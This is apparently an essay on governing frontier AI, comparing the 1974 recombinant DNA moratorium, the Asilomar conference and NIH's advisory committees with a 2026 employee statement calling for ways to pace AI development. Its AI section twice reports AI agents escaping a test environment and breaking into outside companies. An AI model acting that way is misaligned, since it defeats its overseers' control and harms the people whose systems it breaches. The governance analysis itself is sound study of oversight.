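# Coordinating Bodies for Frontier AI: The Recombinant DNA Model and the Problem of Trust

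## Why recombinant DNA research is compared with frontier AI

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often from different species, and copying the result in a living cell. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s. Some of them worried about what they might create, so they postponed certain experiments and asked the US government to set up a committee to study the danger. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the same government to help develop a way to slow their own field if that ever becomes necessary, and people are again discussing the recombinant DNA case. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, written for the broadcaster NPR, Fountain (2026) describes the AI companies' predicament as what economists call a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

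The comparison matters because biology gained coordinating bodies in the 1970s, and some people would like AI to have them too. A coordinating body is any standing group that sets common rules for several developers, reviews their work or governs its pace.

### The technique and the fears

Certain enzymes cut DNA and leave ends that readily stick together again, so a fragment from one organism can join a fragment from another. A biologist can attach the fragment to a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its own chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria copy the foreign DNA as they multiply. By the middle of 1974, laboratories had used this method to put antibiotic-resistance genes and DNA from frogs and fruit flies into bacteria.

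The worry began in June 1971, when Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about Berg's plan to transfer DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) says Pollack knew that SV40 could make hamster cells grow out of control and feared that it might cause cancer in people. Berg dismissed the objection at first, but he dropped the experiment some months later, after talking to friends. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that Pollack was also uneasy because many of the people then handling viruses were biochemists, who thought of them as chemical reagents and lacked a microbiologist's safety habits.

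By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, where it still worked. Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy's president asked Berg for help.

### The 1974 moratorium

Berg's committee responded with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which *Science* printed on 26 July 1974. The letter asked scientists throughout the world to join the committee in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria.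 The letter did not ask scientists to defer joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but warned that nobody should do it lightly. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

*E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so the scientists worried that a new gene put into it might spread among people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. They acknowledged that they had almost no data and that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also accepted that the delay would mean postponing or giving up some worthwhile experiments.

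The eleven scientists who signed the request for a moratorium had no power to enforce it, and many of their colleagues disliked it. Yet Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that researchers universally observed the moratorium. Both took part in the events and were likely to remember them favorably, but the National Library of Medicine's history gives the same account. Science had seen little like it. The nearest parallel in Time's *Doomsday* is from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might reach Germany.

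### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. People came by invitation, and the organisers' criteria favoured scientists doing or planning recombinant DNA research and experts on its hazards, although Cobb thinks the choice was largely Berg's own.

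Cobb's account is most useful on who was missing from the meeting. Niels Jerne, an immunologist whom Berg had put on the organising committee, took no part. He said he was ill, but a colleague recalled that he thought the whole project was wrong. Matthew Meselson, a bacterial geneticist who had campaigned against biological weapons, seems not to have been on any list of people to invite. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, avoided the subject altogether. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, some of whom opposed genetic engineering, sent a document but no representative. One member, Jonathan King, later said it would have been "a set-up" to have a lone left-winger among a hundred and fifty people.

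The meeting also left out some subjects. David Baltimore, opening it for the organisers, ruled out discussion of biological warfare, while remarking that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for it. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the usual explanation, that the recent treaty against biological weapons seemed to have settled the matter, but that cannot be the whole reason. Cobb quotes a working group that wanted the final statement to call for a ban on military uses, and Baltimore's reply that the participants were split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about free inquiry. The Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme using the technique by then. The meeting included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but Berg and Singer say the organisers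 deliberately left out the implications of engineering plants, animals and humans, because time was short and such uses looked remote. Critics have objected to the narrow agenda ever since.

On the last day, the participants debated a draft statement and voted on its amended parts by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead under suitable containment. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, opposed adopting any declaration. The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), stated that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work required only the ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking.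 High-risk work required air locks, negative air pressure and a shower on the way out. Weakened bacteria and plasmids, unable to survive outside the laboratory, would add a biological barrier to the physical ones.

A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes. The levels for all other experiments were provisional. The authors called estimating the risks "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise the levels up or down as evidence came in.

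The participants did not get to one section of the draft, a proposal meant mainly for American institutions, so the organisers cut it. They instead attached to their report an outline of how compliance might be monitored. The NIH took on the task of oversight, issuing guidelines in 1976 with the help of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, it could withhold money from those who ignored the guidelines.

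### Frontier AI and the statement of July 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. General-purpose models can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields, whereas most older AI systems did one job. A few companies build frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese developers are catching up, with open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

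Many AI developers are alarmed by the prospect of AI that does AI research. If models take over designing and training their successors, each generation may arrive faster than the last, and people may lose the ability to understand or control the results. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies.

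*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by employees of the leading companies, appeared a week after that admission. Its signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and political tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. The signatories argue that society may need more time for security measures and oversight, that no company or country dares to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

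Competition between AI companies is a textbook prisoner's dilemma. A company that presses on takes the lead if its rivals slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. Every company therefore presses on, including those that would rather slow down together. According to experts consulted for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

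The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic (nearly half), 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. Nearly a quarter withheld their names. By 2 August, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

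The signatories do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They do not name a body to do the pacing or an event that should trigger it. They also do not speak for the whole industry. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reported that, on the same day as the statement, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented wide access to powerful AI as the safeguard against its control by a few companies and governments. In September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk went further than the statement and asked the industry to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that President Trump dismissed the idea two days later.

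### Four powers

A body that coordinates a field can hold any of four powers. It can give advice that others are free to ignore. It can write rules for everyone who does a certain kind of work. It can approve or stop particular work, as when a committee reads the plan for an experiment and rejects it. Or it can limit how fast the whole field moves, regardless of the merits of any single project.

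Each of these powers requires something different. Giving good advice requires expertise, and making rules work requires someone to enforce them. Reviewers can approve or stop an experiment only if they see the plan before work begins. Setting the pace is the hardest, since it requires knowing what every serious competitor is doing, at home and abroad. Formal powers can also be a poor guide to influence, since a committee that only advises will carry great weight if the agency it advises pays for the research.

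The scientists of 1974 asked for a committee to study hazards and draft guidelines. The whole field voluntarily observed their moratorium for a time, but it covered only two types of experiment, and other work in molecular biology continued. The signatories of 2026 want the means to set the pace of AI development, and the recombinant DNA committees were not designed as a model for that.

### Trust and trustworthiness

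A body is trustworthy if it is competent and would act for the people who rely on it, even at some disadvantage to its own members. Trust is an attitude people take towards a body, and they can hold it whether or not the body is trustworthy. The public may trust a committee that has come to serve the industry it oversees, or distrust one that does its job well.

In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) attributes the trust he thought biologists had won to two things: the scientists with most to gain from the research raised the alarm, and reporters made up more than a tenth of those present at the meeting. Berg was an organiser judging his own meeting, and his claim is only about trust. The openness also had limits, since the organisers recorded the sessions and then proposed that the Academy forbid anyone to copy or distribute the tapes. The later safety record does not prove that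 the scientists deserved the trust they got. Berg could point to hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, but if the danger was slight from the start, a careless committee might have had the same record.

People do not always believe warnings from insiders. When AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

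### Likenesses and differences

In both cases, people doing the work raised the alarm themselves, wanted time to study dangers they could not yet measure, and looked to the US government and to colleagues abroad. The differences are at least as clear. The biologists stopped before they worked out the rules, while the AI signatories ask for tools and continue their work. The biologists could list the experiments that frightened them, but the signatories fear the pace of progress. The harm was hypothetical in 1974, whereas AI agents had already broken into real companies before the 2026 statement appeared. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* noted in 2023 that most recombinant DNA researchers worked in public institutions, while most AI researchers work for private companies. In 2004, Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would succeed with newer disputes.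 He thought economic self-interest and clashes of values had made them far harder to settle.

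## How the recombinant DNA committees worked

The US government created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC, on 7 October 1974, less than three months after *Science* printed the moratorium letter. The committee was to advise the NIH director and two senior officials of the NIH's parent department, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), on how to keep recombinant molecules from spreading and what rules researchers should follow. It could not issue a rule or stop an experiment by itself. The NIH director issued the rules, NIH staff checked grant applications against them, and a committee at each university vouched for the laboratories. The RAC had influence because the NIH relied on it to draft the rules and advise on hard cases.

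### Drafting the Guidelines

The RAC first met in San Francisco, straight after the Asilomar conference. It proposed that scientists follow the Asilomar recommendations until it had written more detailed guidelines, and the NIH agreed. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), a subcommittee under David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the moratorium letter, produced a first draft, and the full committee turned it into a proposal at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975. Many people wrote to criticise the proposal, most of them because they found it too lax. A second subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter of Evergreen State College, revised it. At La Jolla, California, in December, the committee members used a line-by-line comparison of the three versions and voted on them item by item.

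The committee's chairman, DeWitt Stetten, then telephoned the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, to report that the rules were finished. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that Stetten went back to the members with drooping shoulders and mumbled, "He wants to have a public hearing on them." An NIH director could issue guidelines to grantees without a hearing, and many people resented this hearing. Fredrickson thought it was the only way to lower the tension and prepare for the criticism that was sure to follow.

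The hearing took place in February 1976, before the director's general advisory committee and extra consultants from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental work. Fredrickson sent the RAC questions from the hearing, considered its answers, and issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. He issued them before completing the environmental review that federal law appeared to require, partly because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". This account of scientists' self-restraint is less flattering than Berg and Singer's account of the 1974 moratorium, although the two concern different promises.

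The Guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement. The NIH gave the example of putting the part of the monkey virus SV40 that does not cause cancer into an *E. coli* plasmid. The Asilomar wording allowed this with minimal precautions, while the Guidelines required one of the two highest levels of containment. The Guidelines also forbade more experiments. They lacked the legal force of regulations, and Fredrickson notes that their verbs tended to be "should", but researchers had to follow them as a condition of NIH funding. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had applied them to their own grantees. Companies could follow them voluntarily.

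### Physical and biological containment

The Guidelines kept the Asilomar principle of matching containment to the estimated risk, and set out four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches and standard microbiological practice. In a P2 laboratory, staff restricted access during experiments and used a safety cabinet for work likely to release droplets into the air. A P3 laboratory was separated from public areas by air locks or double doors, and air flowed inward from the corridor. Researchers handled open vessels only inside safety cabinets. P4 required a separate building or a sealed zone within one, with showers, treated air and sterilised waste. Researchers handled the organisms through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

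The Guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, which relied on organisms unlikely to survive if they escaped. Most experiments used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut but can survive passing through it and might transfer its plasmids to bacteria that live there. So at EK1, biologists used K-12 with plasmids that could not promote their own transfer, or with certain viruses that infect bacteria. At EK2, they used a version of K-12 with further genetic handicaps, such as a need for nutrients that are scarce in nature or a sensitivity to bile. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than about one in a hundred million copies of a marker gene would survive outside special laboratory conditions. At EK3, the same result also had to be confirmed in animals, including humans or other primates.

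Biological containment relied on the expectation that foreign DNA would usually burden a bacterium. The NIH calculated that a new strain growing 10% more slowly than its natural rivals would fall from 90% of a population to one in a million in about 200 generations, or little more than a week for a fast-growing bacterium. A gene for antibiotic resistance was an obvious exception because it could help its host survive wherever people used the drug.

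The RAC evaluated the test results for each EK2 or EK3 system, and the NIH director certified it. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reports that by January 1977 the NIH had certified one weakened strain for use with either of two plasmids, as well as one modified virus. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

The Guidelines paired a level of physical containment with a level of biological containment, so that if one failed, the other could make up for it. The table gives the pairs that Singer lists for "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and clones the whole mixture in *E. coli* K-12.

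| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Primates, embryonic tissue | P3 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it might contain a gene that worked in people or a virus hidden in the tissue. Embryonic tissue ranked lower because it was less likely to carry such viruses. Researchers who purified a DNA fragment to 99% before cloning it, and showed that it contained no harmful gene, could lower either the physical or the biological containment by one level. These rules were systematic guesses, and the NIH acknowledged that others could have reached different conclusions from so little data.

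Six kinds of experiment stayed off limits altogether:

- cloning DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms, or from cancer viruses of moderate risk
- cloning genes for powerful toxins, such as those of botulism, diphtheria and snake venom
- making recombinants from plant pathogens that were likely to be more virulent or to attack more species
- releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment
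- giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if it was not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could spoil the drug's use
- growing more than ten litres of a recombinant known to make a harmful product

The RAC could make exceptions to the ten-litre limit for work of direct benefit to society.

### The path of an application

A researcher who wanted NIH money for this work began with a form called the Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement. NIH (1978) told applicants to describe each series of experiments, including the source of the DNA, the host cell and the vector (the plasmid or virus that would carry the DNA). Applicants also made the first judgement of risk, because they had to state which containment levels the Guidelines required and how their laboratory would meet them.

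The institutional biosafety committee (IBC), then known as the biohazards committee, came next. The university had to certify that the committee had reviewed the project and found its procedures, staff and facilities adequate. If the laboratory was still under construction, the university could give an assurance instead, but no experiment could begin until the committee had reviewed the finished rooms. The NIH would not consider an application without a certification or an assurance, so a local committee could stop a project before anyone at the NIH saw it. The committee's role was still limited. Fredrickson writes that American scientists did not want local committees to second-guess their experimental plans and felt more comfortable with decisions made centrally.

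William Gartland, the RAC's executive secretary, set out the remaining steps in a June 1976 memo. The application went to a study section, the panel of scientists that judges the merit of grant proposals for the NIH. Its members were to assess for themselves what containment was required and say whether the applicant's plan was good enough. Gartland wanted the NIH to encourage them to reject an application if the precautions were "so inadequate as to be irresponsible".

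If the study section was satisfied, the file went to the Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, a small NIH staff office that Gartland ran. The office could refuse clearance for the grant on safety grounds, whatever the project's scientific merit. When the applicant or the funding institute disputed a refusal, or the office could not decide, the case went to a committee of senior NIH officials and, if necessary, to the RAC. The NIH's Deputy Director for Science made the final decision.

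Stetten held that post in 1976 while also chairing the RAC. The person who led the advisers would therefore also decide whether to take their advice on a disputed application, so the RAC was closer to the final decision than its charter suggests. Uncontested applications did not have to go to the committee, which concentrated on drafting rules, evaluating weakened strains, and considering disputes and requests for lower containment.

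An experiment refused at any stage lost its NIH money. The NIH added one of three footnotes to each award that involved a proposal for recombinant DNA work. One barred the researcher from spending any of the grant on such experiments, another allowed them under the approved memorandum, and the third withheld permission until the NIH had approved a revised memorandum. Researchers also needed written approval before they changed the host, the vector, the DNA or the location of the work. Gartland's memo required scientists with projects already under way in 1976 to end any part that did not comply. Nobody faced a fine or prison, because Congress never passed the bills that would have introduced legal penalties.

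Two further arrangements extended the rules beyond the NIH's own grantees. Before sending recombinant material to another American laboratory, even one with no federal money, a grantee had to obtain a letter in which the recipient promised to follow the Guidelines and stated that its biosafety committee had reviewed the laboratory. The NIH also asked journal editors to have authors describe their containment when they published, because Fredrickson thought this could be a powerful force for conformity among scientists.

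Opponents of the research also went to court, bringing two suits against the NIH in May 1977. In one, the environmental group Friends of the Earth sought to stop all recombinant DNA research. In the other, the plaintiffs sought to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. The court refused them an injunction in March 1978, finding that the NIH had taken a hard look at the consequences.

### The 1978 revision

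The 1976 Guidelines were supposed to change as knowledge grew, but they included no procedure for revision. Within six months, Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revising. Molecular biologists had done most of the writing, and he regretted that they had not consulted more experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Researchers were particularly annoyed at having to ask the NIH about every change to a project. Yet the rules barely changed for two and a half years, while the science advanced.

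Britain wrote its own rules at about the same time and avoided some of this rigidity. Fredrickson compares the American Guidelines to a detailed legal code and the British ones to common law, with minimum rules that a central committee developed as cases came up. The British report did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

The RAC began revising the Guidelines in January 1977. That June, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The NIH published a proposal in September and held a two-day hearing in December, then called further meetings of specialists on viruses and plant diseases. According to Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the next version filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, the government's official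 gazette, and the NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people. The agency received 170 replies. HEW's top lawyer, Peter Libassi, chaired another hearing in September 1978, and the new Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979.

The revision lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. It also set out how to make further changes:

1. Anyone could propose an amendment to the NIH.
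2. The NIH published the proposal in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before a RAC meeting and invited comments.
3. The RAC discussed the proposal and the comments in open session, where members of the public could speak, and voted on a recommendation.
4. The NIH director made the final decision and published it. In June 1981 this task passed to the head of one of the NIH's institutes, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

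The RAC still only advised, but it now did so in public and followed a fixed procedure. The first revision of the Guidelines had taken almost two years, but under this procedure the NIH amended them about every three months.

### Who sat on the committees

Talbot describes the original RAC as a committee of 14 scientists. At the committee's suggestion, a professor of government and a bioethicist joined in 1976. The 1978 revision enlarged it to 25 voting members and reserved at least six places for people who knew about law, professional conduct, public attitudes, the environment, public health, occupational health or related fields. Johnson (1982) records in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that 14 new members joined on 29 December 1978, including six who were not biologists. Interested federal agencies received non-voting seats.

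The power to appoint members moved from the NIH director to the HEW Secretary, Joseph Califano, who had ordered that non-scientists be added. The National Library of Medicine notes that Berg and several other scientists protested, fearing that lay members would not understand the issues. The reserved seats made up about a quarter of the votes, too few to pass or defeat a recommendation on their own.

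In 1976 a university had to set up a local committee and send the NIH a list of its members, and NIH staff could question their qualifications. From 1979 each committee also needed at least two members who had no connection with the institution and represented the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. That requirement still stands, and a committee must have at least five members.

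### One experiment in 1976 and in 1981

Suppose a biologist at an American university wants to find a particular human gene. The biologist plans to cut up all the DNA from a sample of adult tissue, insert the pieces into plasmids, put the plasmids into *E. coli* K-12 and search the resulting colonies for the one that carries the gene.

In the second half of 1976, this counts as a shotgun experiment with primate DNA, so it requires P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No certified EK3 system exists, so the biologist must use P4 with EK2, and only a few P4 facilities are available. Embryonic tissue would require only P3 with EK2. Either way, the biologist fills in the memorandum, the local committee reviews the facilities and procedures, and the application goes to the study section and then to Gartland's office.

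Once the biologist has found the right colony and shown that it contains no harmful genes, the work can move to a P2 laboratory with ordinary K-12, but this also needs the NIH's approval. Gartland's office may decide on its own when there is a precedent, or it may send the data to the RAC.

The NIH then relaxed the requirements in stages. After the general reduction of January 1979, it lowered physical containment for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and allowed a large share of the researchers using that strain to notify only their local committee. It made further reductions that November. Representatives of the IBCs then wrote to ask for more, and the RAC voted to exempt work with K-12 and a few similar hosts. The NIH published the exemption on 1 July 1981. Biologists could now do these experiments at an ordinary bench without filing a memorandum or waiting for approval.

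Johnson estimates that about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so this one amendment released most of the field from the rules. The local committees that administered the rules had requested the amendment, and it went through the procedure set up in 1978.

David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and Allan Campbell wanted to go further. In April 1981 the RAC discussed their proposal to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no punishments. It would have lowered containment for most experiments but kept the list of prohibited experiments. A working group under Susan Gottesman, a bacterial geneticist, disagreed about making the rules voluntary. Gottesman proposed an alternative that kept them binding on institutions with NIH money and required the NIH or a local committee to review certain experiments in advance. The RAC supported it by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982,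 and the NIH adopted it in April.

That June the committee also considered a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, a subject Baltimore had kept off the agenda at Asilomar. It decided against adding one, reasoning that the 1972 treaty already covered such work.

### How the RAC lost its powers

As the rules for laboratory work shrank, the RAC turned to new uses of the technique, especially experiments that put genes into human patients. Morgan, in *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role*, describes the RAC as unsure of its role because the technology had outgrown the committee's original charter and other regulators were getting involved in genetic engineering.

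By 1994 the Guidelines sorted experiments into tiers. The most sensitive, including gene transfer into patients, needed approval from the local committee, review by the RAC and approval by the NIH. A larger group needed only local approval. For some others, researchers just had to notify the local committee when work began, and many experiments were exempt. Patient trials also had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines by law, so researchers running them faced two federal reviews of the same experiment.

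In November 1996, the NIH proposed to resolve this overlap by keeping the RAC but ending its approval of individual gene transfer experiments (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). The committee's membership would also fall from 25 to 15. The change became final on 31 October 1997 (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1997). That left the FDA with the power to stop a trial, although the RAC could still discuss novel experiments in public.

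The RAC's review of individual experiments ended in April 2019, when the NIH stopped requiring researchers to send it their gene transfer plans. The NIH had proposed the change in 2018 because other bodies already collected much the same information. It turned the RAC into the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC, to advise the NIH director on the scientific, safety and ethical questions raised by emerging biotechnologies.

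### What the biosafety committees still do

The IBCs outlasted the committee above them. At institutions with NIH support for recombinant DNA research, they still review such work and must approve any experiment that transfers recombinant genetic material into a person. The NIH director must still approve a few experiments, such as giving a microbe drug resistance that could compromise the treatment of disease, which was one of the concerns behind the 1974 moratorium. Biosafety levels 1 to 4 have replaced P1 to P4.

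NIH is now revising these arrangements. It announced an overhaul of its biosafety policy in September 2025 (NIH, 2025). NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* gives 19 August 2026 as the draft's release date, with comments open until 19 October. NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for that fall.

The draft would widen the committees' responsibilities. The present rules cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, while the new policy would cover known or potential biological hazards to human health (NIH, 2026). An IBC would therefore review work with toxins and natural disease-causing organisms, even if no genes had been altered. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants, or plant pathogens that do not cause human disease.

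The draft would also give the committees more freedom over lower-risk work. At present the full committee must carry out reviews, and it needs the NIH's permission to lower containment for any project. Under the proposed rules, one member or a small group could approve certain classes of experiment for the committee, including most work with well-understood cell lines. The committee could lower containment without the NIH's permission for organisms in the second of four risk groups, which cause disease that is rarely serious and usually treatable. For the two most dangerous groups, the NIH would have to approve the first request to lower containment for each organism. Local committees could then allow the same reduction in later projects with that organism.

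In return, institutions would have to account for more of what they do. Each would need a written assurance of compliance, approved by the NIH and valid for four years. Institutions would report to the NIH any infection acquired in a laboratory, any escape that might endanger the community, and any failure to obtain the committee's approval. They would not have to report minor accidents to the NIH, but they would have to post all their incident reports on a public website. The committees' minutes would follow a standard form, continuing a push for openness that began in 2025.

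The government is bringing back central review for the most dangerous experiments. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biological societies, describes a new federal policy on dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, work that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful). Institutions with federal life-science funding must set up a separate body to review this research, and researchers must attest that their other projects fall outside the definition. Federal oversight will run through a new Independent Third-Party Review Board.

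## The case for a committee led by scientists

Scientists asked for the RAC, wrote most of its rules and held about three-quarters of its votes even after the government added lay members. Admirers think it worked for that reason. Luis Campos, a historian, led a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, he opened it by describing three rival accounts of the 1975 conference: a model of ethical self-government, a needless disruption of research, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who helped organise the 1975 conference, gave the first of these accounts, and supporters of a scientist-led AI committee can build on their argument.

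### The defenders' argument

People who do the research usually see a new danger first. Maxine Singer co-chaired the 1973 conference that alerted the National Academy of Sciences. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes her recollection that participants were discussing the hazards the same evening they heard about the new way of joining DNA. The Academy was slow to respond, as Baltimore recalled in *Asilomar* (2017), so Berg telephoned a few colleagues, and the group wrote its request for a moratorium in one day of meetings. Baltimore told Grace that he knew of nobody who predicted such an easy method, so a regulator would have had no warning.

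Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies, too, usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. But Herzog and colleagues add that judging when a new ability creates a real danger takes experts on weapons and conflict. The biologists may also have known much less about the harm their technique could cause than about what it could do. Grace notes that assessing the hazards of recombinant DNA took virology, bacteriology and epidemiology, and that the participants at Asilomar probably lacked some of this expertise.

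The defenders also value rules that scientists can change. Baltimore thinks the early Guidelines were too strict, but says the NIH could relax them gradually "because they were not law and were judged by scientists". Berg and Singer contrast this with environmental regulation, where governments sometimes act only after a substance has done dramatic harm, and sometimes keep strict rules long after they know the risk is minimal. The NIH had modified the Guidelines nearly 30 times by 2010, according to a paper that Grace quotes.

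For laboratory work, though, the changes after 1976 mostly loosened the rules, as researchers wanted. An AI committee might often have to tighten its rules. *E. coli* K-12 was no more dangerous in 1981 than in 1976, and biologists knew more about it, whereas AI models become more capable every few months. The RAC's history provides little evidence of whether scientists would tighten the rules on their own field as readily as they loosened them. The clearest case of tightening was the step from the Asilomar statement to the 1976 Guidelines.

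Researchers may also be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. Berg thought the Asilomar participants accepted inconvenient recommendations because they wanted the science to move forward and did not want others to set the rules. The moratorium is the best evidence for this, since nobody could enforce it, yet Baltimore knew of no violation except in the Soviet Union. Companies were free to ignore the Guidelines, but Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry followed every RAC recommendation. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists as performing responsibility by announcing their restraint in front of witnesses before anyone could impose it. A biologist who cheated would have broken a promise the field's leaders had made in public.

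Other pressures also helped. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. Grace reports that the talk scared the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Many participants also feared that outsiders would regulate them if they did nothing. Grace attributes the companies' good behaviour partly to their strong incentives to comply and their larger safety budgets. Most of this evidence comes from people who took part. The moratorium also had to hold for only about seven months, in a small field. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder today.

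Scientists can be poor judges of their own experiments. Berg, James Watson and Singer all noticed that some colleagues thought their own work was safe but worried about other people's. Robert Pollack, who raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have rationalised his concern away if it had threatened his own research. Money could have made matters worse. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

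A defender can answer that this is why scientists need a committee, whose members judge other people's experiments. A committee works well for judging a single experiment, but less well for deciding whether the whole field should slow down, because every scientist on it then has something to lose.

Pressure from colleagues can also push scientists towards caution. Boyer called the Asilomar conference a nightmare, and Stanley Cohen recalled that people with contrary views were afraid to express them. If Cohen was right, the participants agreed less than the overwhelming vote suggested.

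### Does the safety record show that the committees worked?

The committees may not deserve credit for recombinant DNA's clean safety record, since Berg and Singer themselves write that the scientists who saw no risk at all have turned out to be right.

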